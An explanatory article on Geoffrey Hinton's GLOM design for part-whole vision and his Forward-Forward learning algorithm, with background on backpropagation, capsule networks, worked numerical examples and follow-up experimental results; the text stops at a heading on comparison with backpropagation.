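# Hinton's GLOM proposal, the Forward-Forward algorithm and mortal computation

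## Before 2021: backpropagation, the brain and capsule networks

The British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton published his proposals for GLOM, the Forward-Forward algorithm and mortal computation in 2021 and 2022, near the end of his time at Google. GLOM is a design for a neural network that represents an image as parts within wholes. The Forward-Forward algorithm trains a network without backpropagation, the standard training method. In mortal computation, learned knowledge works only on the particular hardware that acquired it and is lost when that hardware fails. The proposals grew out of two older problems: how a brain could learn as well as artificial networks do, and how a network with fixed wiring could represent scenes that each have a different structure.

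Hinton studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), he was a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto from 1987 to 1998 and again from 2001 to 2013, and has been emeritus there since January 2014. Between these two periods he set up a computational neuroscience unit at University College London. According to the Vector Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton* page, Google acquired DNNresearch, a start-up that grew out of his Toronto research, in 2013. He worked half-time at Google from March 2013, first as a Distinguished Researcher and from October 2016 as a vice-president and Engineering Fellow, until he left in 2023. In January 2017 he also became the unpaid Chief Scientific Adviser of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

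### Weights, layers and backpropagation

An artificial neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the activity of each unit in the layer below by the strength, or weight, of the connection between them, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its own activity. The weights store everything the network has learned. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

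The hard part of learning from a mistake is working out which weights caused it. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, give the example of a child who misnames a letter. The error may come from connections in visual areas, in speech areas, or in several places at once. Backpropagation solves this problem in artificial networks by sending the output error backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change.

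A simple example shows how, using a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit, and leaving out the fixed function. The weight w1 connects the input to the hidden unit, and w2 connects the hidden unit to the output. If the input is 1, w1 = 2 and w2 = 3, the hidden activity is 2 × 1 = 2 and the output is 3 × 2 = 6. If the target is 5, the output is too high by 1, and the loss, defined here as half the squared error, is 0.5.

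The gradient for a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises:

- gradient for w2 = error × hidden activity = 1 × 2 = 2
- gradient for w1 = error × w2 × input = 1 × 3 × 1 = 3

The second line contains w2 because w2 multiplies any change in w1 before it reaches the output. Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w1 falls to 1.97 and w2 to 2.98, and the output drops from 6 to about 5.87, closer to the target.

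Larger networks follow the same rule, but with sums. In Whittington and Bogacz's description, a hidden unit's error term is found by multiplying each error term in the layer above by the weight of the connection leading to it, adding the results, and multiplying the total by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit its connection comes from times the error term of the unit it leads to. The error calculation starts at the last layer and works back to the first, which is why the method is called backpropagation.

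David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation with a paper in *Nature* in 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the general mathematical technique in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed using it on neural networks in 1974. Hinton credits the basic idea behind the 1986 version to Rumelhart.

### Why many doubt that brains use it

Objections to backpropagation as a model of learning in the brain came quickly, from the neural-network theorist Stephen Grossberg in 1987 and from Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, in 1989. In 2018 Hinton co-authored *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* with Bartunov, Santoro and others, which calls backpropagation "impossible to implement in a real brain" in its first sentence.

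The two-weight network shows the main difficulties. The gradient for w1 depends on w2. A biological synapse can respond to activity on either side of it, but it has no obvious way to detect the strength of another synapse further along. This is the weight transport problem, a term that *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) traces to Grossberg. Learning can't ignore the dependence. If the weights are set to −2 and −3, the output is again 6, with the same error of 1, but the gradient for w1 is now −3, so w1 has to move in the opposite direction. In a full-sized network, the pathway that carries errors backward would need an exact copy of the strengths in the forward pathway. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections between neurons in the cortex are more common than chance would produce, but some pairs lack them, and where they exist their strengths would still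 have to match.

In the backward pass of backpropagation, the error travels back as a separate quantity that does not change the activity of the units it passes through. Bartunov and colleagues point out that known feedback in the brain does influence what neurons do.

Backpropagation also requires the network to store its activities until the error comes back. The gradient for w2, for example, used the hidden activity, 2, which the network had computed before any error existed. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists this storage, and the two distinct phases that go with it, among the reasons backpropagation seems implausible in the cortex. A computer can hold the numbers in memory and stop taking input while it updates, but the eyes keep delivering new images. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin,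 2025) counts the stored activities and the interrupted forward passes as the two main obstacles to running backpropagation on efficient custom chips.

Weight transport has turned out to be the least daunting of these problems. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent errors backward through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights, and the networks still learned. In the small example, replacing w2 with a fixed 0.7 in the gradient for w1 gives 0.7 instead of 3, which is too small but has the correct sign. This method, called feedback alignment, still needs a separate channel for errors.

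Other researchers have tried to remove that channel. Whittington and Bogacz review networks in which extra "error" neurons settle to roughly the values that backpropagation would compute, so each synapse can change using only the activity at its two ends. They conclude that such models overturn the old belief that the algorithm is too complicated for a brain. However, this design pairs each error neuron with one partner, and the brain does not seem to be wired that way. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, have since built a simulated cortex that drops the one-to-one pairing and learns continuously, without separate phases. Their simulation shows that such a circuit could work, and they list predictions that experiments could test to find out whether the cortex contains one.

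Plausible rules have also had trouble with difficult tasks. Bartunov and colleagues compared backpropagation with feedback alignment and with target propagation, in which learned feedback connections give each layer a target pattern of activity. The alternatives came close to backpropagation on handwritten digits. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, backpropagation misclassified 71.4% of test images in a network without shared weights, a biologically doubtful shortcut. Feedback alignment misclassified 93.1% and the best version of target propagation 98.3%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The team thought it was too early to dismiss the methods, because engineers had spent years tuning networks to suit backpropagation. Still, *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey from August 2026, finds that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's combination of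 scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware.

For most of his career, Hinton had been on both sides of the debate over whether the brain uses backpropagation. Among earlier attempts to find a learning rule that a brain could use, Bartunov and colleagues cite two of his: the Boltzmann machine of 1985, with David Ackley and Terrence Sejnowski, and "recirculation" of 1988, with James McClelland. In 2020 he co-wrote a review, *Backpropagation and the Brain*, which argued that feedback connections might nudge neural activity and that the resulting differences could serve as error signals. In *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton (2021) criticized that proposal for assuming a separate phase for the nudges to flow back, which seemed to him implausible for a brain processing a continuous stream of images. His next attempt at a learning rule that a brain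 could use was the Forward-Forward algorithm.

### Weight sharing, distillation and contrastive learning

Weight sharing means using the same weights at every location of an image within one network. Convolutional networks, for years the dominant type in image recognition, rely on it. A detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner also works everywhere else, and the network has fewer weights to learn and store. In the ImageNet test, a convolutional network trained by backpropagation had an error rate of 63.9%, against 71.4% for the network without sharing. Bartunov and colleagues see no evidence that neurons in different places can hold exactly equal weights, so a brain presumably has to learn the same things many times or spread the knowledge in some other way.

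Distillation is one such route. A student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network, so knowledge passes between them without copying weights. Those outputs can carry more information than a label. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90% chance of being a cat, 9% of being a dog and 1% of being a truck, the student can also learn that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Hinton considers it less effective than sharing weights, but it allows the two networks to differ internally and even to receive their input in different forms.

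Contrastive learning trains a network on pairs of examples without labels. The network turns each example into an embedding vector, a list of numbers that represents it. Training pulls the vectors together for pairs that should agree, such as two crops of one photograph, and keeps them apart for pairs that should differ, such as crops of two photographs. The pairs that should differ, called negative examples, guard against collapse, in which the network could make all the vectors agree by shrinking them to almost nothing, leaving them with very little information. Hinton worked on early forms of the idea with Suzanna Becker in the 1990s and co-wrote an influential version for images in 2020.

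### Capsule networks

Hinton's other long-running project concerned what a network should represent. He cites psychological evidence that people see a scene as a part-whole hierarchy, such as a nostril in a nose, a nose in a face and a face on a person, and that they keep track of how each part is positioned within its whole. A conventional program can record this hierarchy as a parse tree, a branching diagram of what belongs to what. For each new image, it allocates memory for every item in the tree and adds pointers from wholes to parts. A fixed neural network cannot allocate a new group of neurons to each node of each new tree, because what a neuron does depends on its weights, and these cannot change completely from one image to the next.

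Hinton's first answer was capsules, groups of neurons that each represent one part or object and its properties, including its pose (position, size and orientation). The network has built-in capsules for every type of part that might appear in each region of the image. Each image activates a few of them, and the active capsules and the links between them form the tree. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) compares this to carving a sculpture from a rock.

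The links come from a procedure they call routing by agreement:

1. Each capsule multiplies its activity vector by a learned matrix for every possible parent in the layer above. The result is a prediction of the parent's vector. A nose capsule, for instance, predicts where a face would be and how it would be tilted.
2. The capsule divides its output among the possible parents, at first equally, using coefficients that sum to 1.
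3. Each parent adds up the predictions it receives and rescales the sum s to a length of |s|² / (1 + |s|²), keeping its direction. A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01 and one of length 10 to about 0.99, so the length can serve as the probability that the object is present.
4. Where a prediction points the same way as the parent's vector, the coefficient for that parent goes up and the others go down. The procedure then returns to step 2.

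Three rounds of routing were usually enough. If the capsules for the nose, mouth and both eyes predict the same face, their outputs converge on the face capsule. Chance alignments of unrelated parts produce few matching predictions.

The design was also expected to handle changes in viewpoint better. The position of a nose relative to its face stays the same however the head turns, so a matrix that represents this relation should also work for views that were not in the training data. A convolutional network can handle shifts across the image, but it needs many more detectors or training pictures to handle rotation and other distortions.

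Capsule networks did well on small problems. Sabour and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.25% on handwritten digits, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many weights. On pairs of heavily overlapping digits, the error rates were 5.2% for the capsule network and 8.1% for a convolutional one. After training on undistorted digits, a capsule network recognised 79% of slightly distorted ones, while a comparable convolutional network recognised 66%. Capsule networks did less well on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where seven of them voting together had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as the first convolutional networks tried on it. Capsules do best when they can account for everything in the picture, and Sabour and colleagues put the weaker result down partly to backgrounds that varied too much for this. These experiments did not address how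 brains learn, since the networks were trained by backpropagation and shared weights across the image.

Two more versions followed. The first, in 2018, represented poses as matrices and looked for clusters among the parts' predictions. Hinton later identified a flaw in this version. The predictions stayed fixed while the network grouped them, even though some parts can't support a definite prediction. For example, a circle that might be an eye has no orientation, and its position in a face depends on whether it is the left or right eye. The second version, in 2019, learned without labels and let the parts influence one another before they made predictions.

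Capsule networks remained impractical for large image datasets. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) attributes this to the repeated clustering, which slowed both training and use and prevented capsules from being applied to tasks like ImageNet. By 2021 Hinton agreed that capsules had "not scaled well to larger datasets", and contrasted them with really practical ideas, "which just want to work". He also withdrew one of the original arguments against convolutional networks, that they discard the positions of parts, writing that it rested on a common misunderstanding of how they store position.

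Hinton's deeper criticism was that capsules force a choice between broad and narrow types of part. A car headlight and an eye are both round things that come in pairs at the front of something larger. If one capsule handles both, its activity cannot indicate whether the whole is a car or a face. If separate capsules handle them, the network cannot share what the two have in common and has to learn it twice. Hinton gives no experiment that separates this weakness from the amount of computation routing requires, so it is uncertain how much each contributed to the problems with capsules. He designed GLOM to remove the forced choice by giving up capsules reserved for particular types of part.

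## 2021: GLOM, a design for seeing parts and wholes

GLOM is an imaginary system that Hinton introduced in a February 2021 paper. The paper begins, "This paper does not describe a working system", and reports no implementation. Hinton had started writing a design document for a real system, but ended up mainly explaining the reasons for his design choices. The name comes from the slang phrase "glom together". For the design, Hinton drew on capsules, distillation, contrastive learning and the transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models.

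### Columns, levels and islands

GLOM divides an image into a grid of locations, which can be single pixels or small patches, and assigns a column of neurons to each. The columns all have the same structure and weights. Each column has about five levels, and each level holds an embedding vector for whatever occupies that location at one scale. In a photograph of a party, one column might come to represent a nostril at the lowest level, then the nose, the face, the person and, at the top, the whole party.

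Two networks connect each level to the next. The bottom-up network takes the vector for a part, such as a nose, and predicts the vector for the whole, in this case a face. The top-down network does the reverse, but it also receives the location as an input, so it can predict a nose at one location and a mouth at another from the same face vector. The face vector has to include the face's position, size and orientation so that the network can calculate where in the face the location falls.

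Every location within the face should end up with nearly the same vector at the face level. Hinton calls such a set of locations an island, and islands take the place of the nodes in a parse tree. One level down, the same locations split into smaller islands for the nose, the mouth and the eyes. The vector one level up in the same column represents the whole that the nose belongs to, so the network needs no pointers and no neurons reserved for noses. An object's vector covers all its parts, so if some parts are pale green and others mauve, every location has the compound colour "pale-green-or-mauve" at the object level.

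GLOM stores the face vector at hundreds of locations, which seems wasteful, but Hinton compares this to every cell in the body carrying the full genome, even though a brain cell doesn't need the instructions for a liver. The copies also help while the network is interpreting an image, because each location can hold its own guess, or a blend of two guesses, until the columns agree. The fixed number of levels seems more limiting, since people can think about anything from stars to atomic nuclei. Hinton answers that people reuse the same levels for different scales, so a face can be a part at one moment and the entire scene at the next.

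### One update

GLOM treats a still image as a film of identical frames. At each time step, the vector at each level of each column becomes a weighted average of four contributions:

1. the bottom-up network's prediction from the level below
2. the top-down network's prediction from the level above
3. the vector's own previous value
4. an average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns, in which similar vectors count for more

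The fourth contribution uses attention. The attention weight that location x gives to location y is

w_xy = exp(β L_x · L_y) / Σ_z exp(β L_x · L_z)

Here L_x and L_y are the vectors at the two locations, and L_x · L_y is their scalar product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The sum in the denominator runs over every location that x attends to, and β sets how strongly attention favours similar vectors. GLOM recalculates the attention weights at every step, unlike the learned weights of its networks.

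Suppose location x has the vector (1, 0) and attends to itself, to a location with (0.8, 0.6) and to one with (0, 1). The scalar products are 1, 0.8 and 0. At β = 1 their exponentials are 2.72, 2.23 and 1, which add up to 5.94. Dividing each exponential by this total gives the attention weights.

| | Weight for (1, 0) | Weight for (0.8, 0.6) | Weight for (0, 1) | Resulting average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
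| β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | (0.76, 0.39) |
| β = 5 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | (0.94, 0.17) |

At β = 5, the vector that differs most from location x's own has almost no influence on x. To complete the update, suppose the prediction from below is (0.9, 0.3), the prediction from above is (0.8, 0.5), and all four contributions have equal weight. The new vector is then (0.91, 0.24). Hinton expected the weights to change as the network settles, because the prediction from below is the most reliable at first and the other sources improve later. β could also rise as the interpretation becomes firmer.

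### Training and the danger of collapse

Attention averaging on its own would eventually merge all the vectors. If all three locations in the example apply only the fourth contribution, at β = 5, one step reduces the angle between the first two vectors from 37 to 22 degrees, but the angle between the second and third only from 53 to 52. Similar vectors therefore merge first, but after enough steps all three become identical. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025) shows more generally that, for vectors of fixed length and a large class of interactions that depend only on scalar products, the only stable end state is a single cluster. The result extends to a simplified form of the attention in transformers. In GLOM, the predictions from the levels above and below have to keep the islands apart.

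GLOM would learn by filling in missing regions of images, using backpropagation through all the time steps. An extra term in the training objective rewards agreement between each new vector and the predictions from the neighbouring levels, which encourages islands to form. But this term also rewards shrinking all the vectors, so training could also cause the kind of collapse that contrastive learning prevents with negative examples.

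But the usual contrastive pairs do not suit object-level vectors. If one crop of a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and another shows the ball and a child, their vectors should match at the scene level but not at the object level. Hinton proposed making the vectors at two locations similar only if both locations belong to the same object. He thought GLOM might not need negative examples, because each location's vector only has to match those it already resembles, and the network can achieve that almost perfectly without shrinking the vectors. He had no experiment to support this, and later attempts to build GLOM ran into collapse.

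### Differences from capsules and transformers

Like capsule networks, GLOM looks for agreement among the parts' predictions, but it represents the type of part as a vector in a continuous space. Arms and legs can therefore have similar vectors, and the network can reuse what it has learned about one for the other. GLOM also needs no routing, because each location builds its own vector for the whole. A vague prediction can become sharper as information arrives from higher levels and from neighbouring columns.

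In a transformer, learned weights turn each embedding vector into a query, a key and a value. The network compares one location's query with the keys of the others, then averages their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. A location that might contain a mouth would need one query to find a nose in the right place and another to find an eye. In GLOM, the mouth, the nose and the eye each predict a face, and the network only has to check whether the predictions agree. The embedding vector can therefore serve as query, key and value. GLOM also uses the same weights at every time step, while a standard transformer has different weights in each layer. Transformers run several attention calculations, or heads, in parallel, and GLOM turns these into the levels of the hierarchy.

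GLOM is meant to be easier to interpret than other neural networks. Its individual neurons may be just as hard to understand, but nearly identical vectors are easy to find, so a researcher could see how the network had divided up an image. Hinton suggested that researchers could likewise see how a language model with the same structure parses a sentence.

### The brain as a "giant distillery"

All GLOM columns share their weights, which a brain cannot do. Hinton proposes that columns instead train one another by distillation. At each level, the four contributions form a consensus, and the bottom-up and top-down networks in each column learn to predict it. Since the consensus includes contributions from other columns, knowledge spreads without copying weights. The networks only need to end up computing the same function. Distillation does not require identical inputs, so it also suits a retina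 whose resolution falls towards the edges. Before the networks converge, the average of their different predictions for the same face tends to be more accurate than any single prediction.

This arrangement could also explain how the visual system learns so much from so little experience. It has about 10¹³ synapses, but a child makes only about 10⁹ fixations in the first ten years, which leaves 10,000 synapses for each fixation. If 10,000 columns learn the same thing, each has only about 10⁹ synapses to train. Every fixation gives every column a training example, so the number of examples rises to 10⁹ × 10⁴ = 10¹³, or 10,000 for each synapse in a column. Hinton acknowledges that many of these examples are highly correlated, so the real advantage is smaller than this ratio.

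If negative examples turn out to be necessary, the brain would have to process them without interrupting the stream of images from the eyes. Hinton suggested that it does so during sleep, an idea from conversations with Terrence Sejnowski in 1983 and 2020. The top level would generate sequences, the top-down networks would fill in the levels below, and the bottom-up networks would learn to push apart vectors that had drifted too close during the day. In preliminary experiments on handwritten digits, learning still worked when a long run of positive updates came before a long run of negative ones. Performance fell after much positive-only learning, but a little negative learning quickly restored it. Hinton thought this might explain why several days without sleep cause confusion. The experiments show that a network can tolerate a delay between positive and negative updates, but they give no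 evidence that sleeping brains learn this way.

The consensus provides a target for the output of each bottom-up or top-down network, but these networks also have hidden layers, and the target alone does not determine how their weights should change. Backpropagation would solve this problem in a computer. Hinton left open how the brain might solve it and promised another paper on that question.

### Tests with ellipses and small images

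Hinton's group ran the first test. In *Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts*, Culp, Sabour and Hinton (2022) built a small version called eGLOM with two levels, one for parts and one for whole objects. Every object consists of five ellipses. A single ellipse might be an eye, a mouth or part of a sheep, so only the arrangement identifies the object. The network receives six numbers for each ellipse instead of pixels, and learns from 500,000 examples labelled with the correct objects and their poses.

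When a scene contained two overlapping objects, eGLOM separated them almost perfectly, but it failed when Culp and colleagues removed attention. It needed at least five updates to settle. For comparison, they trained an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. With one object from 20 possible types, the mean squared error for the whole object was 0.000026 for eGLOM and 0.01 for the autoencoder, which had more than twice as many weights. When they moved or resized one or two ellipses, eGLOM still recognised the object and largely corrected the faulty parts. They also trained eGLOM on half of all possible rotations and tested it on the rest. Its errors grew as the angles got further from those it was trained on, but it could still classify objects to some extent.

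These results support GLOM's way of resolving ambiguous parts. They are weaker evidence that islands form naturally, because the labels gave all five ellipses of an object the same target, which pushed their vectors together. The autoencoder was also a weak baseline, even though it received the ellipses in a fixed order, which simplified its task. Culp and colleagues list a transformer baseline, training without labels and input from pixels as next steps.

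Agglomerator, a system from the University of Trento, does use pixels. In *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022), Garau, Bisagno and colleagues gave it a grid of up to 8 × 8 columns and the four-part update. They trained it first by contrastive learning with class labels and then as a classifier. The table compares its error rates with those they list for the 2017 capsule network and for ResNet-110, a convolutional network.

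| Test images | Agglomerator | Capsule network | ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.30% | 0.25% | 2.10% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 7.43% | 6.38% | 5.10% |
| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 11.15% | 10.6% | 6.41% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 40.97% | 82.00% | 27.76% |

On the two photograph datasets, ResNet-110 had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet. Agglomerator outperforms capsule networks most clearly on the 100-class dataset. This fits the argument that reserving each capsule for one type of part becomes a handicap as objects become more varied.

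The evidence for islands is thinner. Garau and colleagues show pictures of a few examples in which neighbouring vectors point in similar directions at higher levels, but they do not measure how well the islands match real parts. They also tried removing attention, which is meant to form the islands. After 100 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 12.7% without attention and 12.8% with it. They maintain that islands cannot emerge without attention, but if so, the islands did not improve classification accuracy.

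Asynchronous Perception Machines use a different part of GLOM, the idea that one network can produce the right vector for any location on request. Modi and Rawat (2024), in *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, compress an image into a single vector, combine it with a code for each location, and feed each combination into the same small network. They train this network so that the average of its outputs over all locations matches a summary of the image from a large teacher network, which was trained to match images with text. The small network starts from random weights for every test image and learns from that one summary, usually in about 20 steps.

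With the strongest teacher, the method classified 84.6% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 81.6% for the teacher alone. With another teacher, running 20 steps took about half as much computation as adapting the teacher itself. After 250 steps on one image, the vectors began to cluster by object and part, though the evidence is again visual. The system's columns do not interact, so it lacks the attention that is supposed to produce islands in GLOM. It also depends on a teacher already trained on a huge dataset.

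### Synchronising neurons and constrained attention

The same two researchers returned to GLOM in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies* (Modi and Rawat, 2026), a preprint dated 20 October. They write that an implementation "has continued to remain elusive". They report that their earlier system collapsed on ordinary supervised tasks and failed to divide images into regions. Contrastive learning and filling in missing regions, two of the remedies in the 2021 proposal, proved too slow. They also found that, contrary to their assumption, the internal layers of transformers do not naturally encode part-whole hierarchies.

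Modi and Rawat suggest that GLOM may need a new kind of neuron, and point to one from Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*. Each of these neurons is a vector of fixed length that rotates. The idea comes from the Kuramoto model of how oscillators such as flashing fireflies fall into step, in which the angle θ_i of each oscillator changes at the rate

ω_i + Σ_j J_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

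Here ω_i is the oscillator's natural speed. A positive connection J_ij pulls two oscillators into alignment, while a negative one pushes them towards opposite directions. Neurons that respond to the same object can then synchronise, much as locations in GLOM form an island.

Miyato and colleagues trained such networks without labels and compared the resulting clusters with the true outlines of objects. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, the average overlap with individual objects was 52.0%, higher than for any other method they list. On the COCO photographs it was 31.3%, compared with 35.0% for the best other method. Earlier networks based on synchrony had performed poorly on natural images. The tests measured only whole objects, so they don't show whether synchrony can also represent the parts within them. *Kuramoto Attention* (2026) builds a similar synchronising step into a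 transformer and tests it on language modelling.

Other work restricts which locations can influence one another. Modi and Rawat argue that standard attention draws all the vectors towards one average because every location keeps some influence, however small. The same thing happens in the three-vector example. They cite Krause synchronization transformers, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, as a form of constrained attention that appears to encourage clusters. In their own system, only nearby vectors influence each location, and by the end of training only the most dominant one does. The system is also meant to keep a constant angle between the vector for a part and the vector for its whole, so that the levels do not merge.

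They demonstrate it on photographs of faces, using a five-level hierarchy that runs from 11 classes, such as left eyebrow and upper lip, to two, face and background. They give scores for only one face, with accuracies of 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2% at the five levels. The network learned from labels at every level, and the hierarchy was the same for all faces, so this does not yet test GLOM's central idea, that each image should get its own structure. Modi and Rawat also report "competitive accuracies" after training on a single example, but leave the quantitative results for a later paper, which did not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

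## 2022: the Forward-Forward algorithm and its tests since

Hinton published the Forward-Forward algorithm in December 2022, in a paper subtitled "Some Preliminary Investigations". The algorithm addresses the question, which he had left open in GLOM, of how a layer could learn without errors sent back from later layers. It replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, one on positive data (real or correctly labelled examples) and one on negative data (false or wrongly labelled examples). Dooms, Tsang and Oramas explain in *The Trifecta* (2023) that each layer changes its own weights to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data.

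### Goodness and the local loss

A layer's goodness measures how strongly it responds, usually as the sum of its squared activities. A threshold θ separates high goodness from low. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the probability that an input is positive, according to one layer, as

p(positive) = σ(Σ_j a_j² − θ)

Here a_j is the activity of unit j, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Goodness exactly at the threshold gives a probability of 0.5. Each layer then minimises its own loss, which *FFR* (2026) writes as

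log(1 + e^(θ − g⁺)) + log(1 + e^(g⁻ − θ))

where g⁺ is the layer's goodness for a positive example and g⁻ its goodness for a negative one.

If a layer has three units and a threshold of 3, and a positive example produces the activities (1, 0.5, 2), the goodness is 1 + 0.25 + 4 = 5.25. This is 2.25 above the threshold, and σ(2.25) is 0.90.

| | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | (1, 0.5, 2) | (0.5, 1, 1) |
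| Goodness | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| Goodness minus threshold | 2.25 | −0.75 |
| Probability of being positive | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Contribution to the loss | 0.10 | 0.39 |

The layer classifies both examples correctly, but its error is larger for the negative example (0.32) than for the positive one (0.10). Each weight's update is proportional to this error and to the activities at both ends of the connection. The activities are available at the connection, and the error is a single number for the whole layer. The update therefore needs no weights from other layers, which avoids the weight transport problem, and the layer can discard its activities without waiting for an error to come back from later layers.

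Before passing its activities on, the layer divides them by their length, which is the square root of the goodness. The positive vector has length 2.29 and becomes (0.44, 0.22, 0.87). Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025) explain in *Mono-Forward* that this stops the next layer from using the length to tell positive from negative examples. Without normalisation, a second layer could copy its input, get a goodness of 5.25 for the positive example and 2.25 for the negative one, and separate them without learning anything new. With normalisation, copying gives both examples a goodness of 1, so the second layer has to use the relative activities of the units.

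This also has a drawback, since the length may contain useful information about the label. Dooms and colleagues found that each layer had to separate the examples again, and that accuracy levelled off or fell in deeper layers. *Gauge-Fixing the Forward-Forward Objective* (2026) proposes a derivation for the sum of squares and the normalisation, which, according to the paper, previously had none.

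### Labels, negative data and classification

In the supervised version, the network receives the label as part of the image. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset have a black border, and the first ten pixels of each image stand for the ten digits (Adamson 2025, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*). A picture of a 7 is a positive example if the pixel for 7 is switched on and a negative one if the pixel for 4 is switched on instead. Because the two inputs differ only in the label, the network has to learn which shapes go with which labels.

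To classify a new image, the program tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness across the layers. This takes ten passes for ten digits and would take 1,000 for ImageNet's categories. Hinton also proposed a version that needs only one pass, but *Reshaping the Forward-Forward Algorithm with a Similarity-Based Objective* (2025) notes that it was less accurate.

In training without labels, the real images are the positive data, and the negative data come from altering or merging those images or from the network's own output. *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports that Hinton advised changing the long-range correlations in an image while keeping the short-range ones. Joining large patches from images of two digits does this, because the strokes still look normal but the overall shape does not.

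Forward-Forward removes some of backpropagation's biological difficulties, but its need for negative examples adds another. Gong and colleagues see little evidence that brains generate explicit negative examples, though Hinton had suggested sleep as a source of them when he proposed GLOM.

### The first results

On MNIST, Hinton's network with four layers of 2,000 units had an error rate of about 1.36%, compared with 1.4% for backpropagation. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) reports a replication with an error rate of 1.37%. The replication took some trial and error because the original paper omitted the threshold and several other settings. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 10 improved performance by about 8% but made learning much slower.

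The photographs in CIFAR-10 were harder to classify. Hinton used networks with two or three hidden layers in which each unit saw only an 11 × 11 patch of the image, without weight sharing. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026) gives Hinton's error rates as 41 to 46% for Forward-Forward and 37 to 39% for backpropagation on comparable networks.

Adamson trained 300 networks on MNIST to see how individual layers develop. The networks had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 hidden layers of 100 or 1,000 units each, and each of the ten designs was trained from 30 different starting points. Deeper layers took longer to reach 70% accuracy at telling positive from negative examples. The delay at a given depth was the same however many layers came after it, as expected when later layers don't influence earlier ones. The whole network's accuracy followed that of the shallow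 layers more closely than that of the deep ones. Each network made only 30 passes through one easy dataset, so the deep layers might have caught up with more training.

### Redesigned networks

Later variants have raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59% to around 90%, but they have also changed the method. Dooms and colleagues made three changes:

- They replaced the threshold with a loss called SymBa, from earlier work by Lee and Song, which rewards the gap between positive and negative goodness. In the worked example this gap is 3.
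- They replaced length normalisation with batch normalisation, which rescales activities using statistics from a whole batch of images and lets some of the previous layer's prediction through.
- They trained layers in overlapping pairs, so that each layer also learned to help the next one.

Their 12-layer convolutional network reached about 84%, but errors now travel back one layer, so training is no longer strictly local. *HCL-FF* (2026) also argues that the batch normalisation lets goodness leak through, which causes overfitting and makes deep networks harder to train.

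Yousefiramandi's network has four blocks, each with several transformer-like layers. It uses backpropagation within each block but not between blocks, and reaches 90.5%.

Another approach still trains each layer locally but gives it more information than a true-or-false judgement. In *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel–Class Assignment*, Ghader, Kheradpisheh and colleagues (2026) train each layer to score all ten classes and give the correct one the highest score. This requires neither negative data nor a second pass, and a 17-layer network reaches 89.4%. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) also trains each convolutional layer on all the classes at once and reaches 91.8%.

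| System | Negative data | How far errors travel backward | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton (2022) | Yes | Within a layer | 59% |
| Dooms and colleagues | Yes | Between neighbouring layers | About 84% |
| Yousefiramandi | Yes | Within a block of several layers | 90.5% |
| Ghader and colleagues | No | Within a layer | 89.4% |
| Chen | No | Within a layer | 91.8% |

The two systems without negative data keep Hinton's local training but drop his contrast between true and false examples. Training layers with their own classifiers is older than Forward-Forward, and Chen cites examples from 2015 and 2019. The two systems' results are therefore better evidence for local learning in general than for Hinton's rule.

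### How far behind backpropagation?

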